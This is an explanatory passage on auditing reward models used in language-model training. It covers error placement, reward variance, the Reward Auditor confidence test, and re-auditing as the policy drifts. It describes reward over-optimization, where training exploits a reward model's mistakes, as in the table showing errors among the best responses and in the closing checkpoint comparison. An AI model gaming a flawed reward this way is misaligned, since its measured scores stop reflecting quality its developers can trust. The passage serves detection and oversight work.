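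The formula also shows why it matters where errors occur. Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the worst 22.4% of responses, and another reverses the best 22.4%. Each ranks a pair wrongly only when both responses are in the reversed group, so both models have an error rate of 0.224² ≈ 5% on random pairs. The table shows how often the trained model's response would beat a random response from the original model, calculated with Zhang and colleagues' formula.

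| Strength of training (1/β) | Perfect reward model | Worst responses reversed | Best responses reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 81% | 78% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Errors among the worst responses do almost no harm, but errors among the best responses cause over-optimization, in which quality rises at first and then falls as training gets stronger.

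Real reward models can be much less accurate on good responses. Zhang and colleagues tested rewards based on written checklists against the preferences of an AI judge. The rewards agreed with the judge on 66% to 70% of pairs from a weaker language model but only 40% to 49% of pairs from a stronger one. They counted ties as errors, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the rewards were worse than guessing.

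A related danger is that the reward relies on a feature that correlates with good responses in the preference data but not in deployment. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which training on such a reward lowers the share of acceptable responses, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

### Harmless errors and flat rewards

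Some reward model errors do no harm in training, and a few help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues analysed policy gradient methods, which include PPO, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). These methods make a response more likely when it scores above the current average for the model being trained. If two poor responses both score below that average, it hardly matters which one the reward model prefers. Giving a mediocre response too low a score can speed up training, because the model being trained might otherwise settle on that response before finding a better one.

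They also proved that errors on extremely rare responses have little effect on reinforcement learning, but the bad responses in the best-of-64 example are too common for this guarantee to apply. With typical values set to 1 and the largest possible scoring error, keeping the effect below 5 percentage points for one unit of the theorem's training time requires a starting probability of no more than about two in a million. The example's 1% share is far above that. At that share, if training samples 16 responses per prompt, about 15% of prompts will produce at least one bad response.

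Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design an accuracy measure that ignores errors on responses scoring below the model's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Training results also depend on the size of the reward margins. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how much scores vary across a language model's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two random responses. If it is close to zero, training improves the model slowly, even when every ranking is right. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

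Their experiments used another reward model as the true reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of responses from the language model being trained and from other models. They also made a reward model that ranked responses perfectly but scored them closer together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Error rate on other models' responses | Error rate on the trained model's responses |
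|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 24.2% | 36.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 23.8% | 41.3% |
| Perfect rankings, compressed scores | 0.111 | 0% | 0% |

The perfect ranker improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. These figures come from only six reward models, including the artificial one. Over longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

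Reward variance needs no human labels, so an auditor can calculate it alongside the error rate, after putting the scores of different reward models on a common scale.

### Testing confidence with Reward Auditor

Reward Auditor, which Zang and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests whether small changes to a prompt or response make a reward model less confident. For each pair whose preferred response is known, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the margin into the probability that the preferred response wins. It then repeats the calculation after altering the text.

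For example, if typos reduce the margin from 2 to 0.5, confidence falls from 88% to 62%, though the ranking is still right. Comparing each pair with its own altered version also makes the test sensitive, because differences between easy and hard pairs largely cancel.

The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. If confidence drops by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect size is 0.25. With 100 pairs, the test statistic is 0.25 × √100 = 2.5.

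To test whether chance could explain this, the method randomly flips the signs of the individual changes many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If 4 of 999 random versions give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.5%. A reward model fails if the p-value is below the significance level and the effect size exceeds a limit the auditor chooses.

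Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with five changes to prompts, such as typos or an irrelevant web link, and five changes to responses, such as synonyms or translation. On chat prompts, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models. The other four showed no significant fall in confidence under any change. Six of the ten changes significantly lowered the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2.

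The effect size can be large even when the fall is just 1 point on almost every pair, because the falls vary so little. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive constant changes its confidence but not its rankings.

To test the link with training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. They used each to train one language model on ordinary data and another on altered data, and GPT-5 compared the two. The higher a reward model's risk score, the less often the language model trained on altered data tended to win (correlation −0.881).

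That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reward models came from the two extremes. If every low-risk model beat every high-risk one but the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average about −0.76. The comparison also measures how much the altered data hurt training, so a reward model that produced equally poor language models with the original and altered data would look robust.

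Reward Auditor can test thousands of altered pairs without new labels, but it can't check whether the original labels are right. It could also pass a reward model that ranks every pair wrongly, as long as the alterations don't lower the model's confidence further. In a spot-check, people can check both the rankings and whether an alteration has changed which response is better. An auditor could use Reward Auditor to find the alterations that affect the scores most, then ask people to judge a random sample of those pairs.

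### Auditing while the model changes

These results suggest that an auditor should sample pairs from the language model being trained. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the lowest error rate on other models' responses, apart from the artificial reward model, had the highest error rate on the trained model's own responses.

Wen and colleagues found weaker support for this advice. Taking test responses from the model being optimized raised the correlation between accuracy and regret from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling. Their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, and those errors probably affected accuracy on all kinds of responses. Sampling from the model being optimized should matter more when reward models learned from different kinds of responses. It is also the only way to estimate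 the error rate on the pairs that training uses.

That error rate can change during training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute over-optimization to this change. The reward model is trained on the original language model's responses, but further training moves the language model towards responses unlike those. In their simple two-dimensional example, the reward model was accurate at first but quickly got worse as the policy changed. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes some newer methods that also update the reward model during training, so an early audit may concern a reward model that is no longer in use.

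An auditor could reuse old labels by giving more weight to pairs that the current model is more likely to produce, but new labels are safer because these weights soon become very uneven. If training makes each word of two 200-word responses just 1% more likely, the weight of that pair rises by a factor of about 54. Ackermann and colleagues used a similar method to retrain reward models, but had to flatten the weights so much that a weight of 1,000 became roughly 1. In one set of their runs, changing the penalty for moving away from the original model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model raised it only to between 68.6% and 71.7%.

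Repeating the audit raises the overall risk of a false alarm, just as checking the results repeatedly does within a single audit. With five audits, limiting the risk to 1% in each keeps the overall risk below 5%, but each audit then needs about 318 perfectly labelled pairs instead of 221. The risk of a miss at each checkpoint stays at 10%.

Between full audits, the auditor can check a few dozen pairs that compare the top-scoring response with a random one. These checks can reveal a severe problem like the one in the best-of-64 example, but they don't measure the error rate on ordinary pairs.

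People can also compare each checkpoint's responses with those of the original language model. If the average score keeps rising but people prefer the newer checkpoints' responses less often, training has probably started to exploit the reward model's mistakes.
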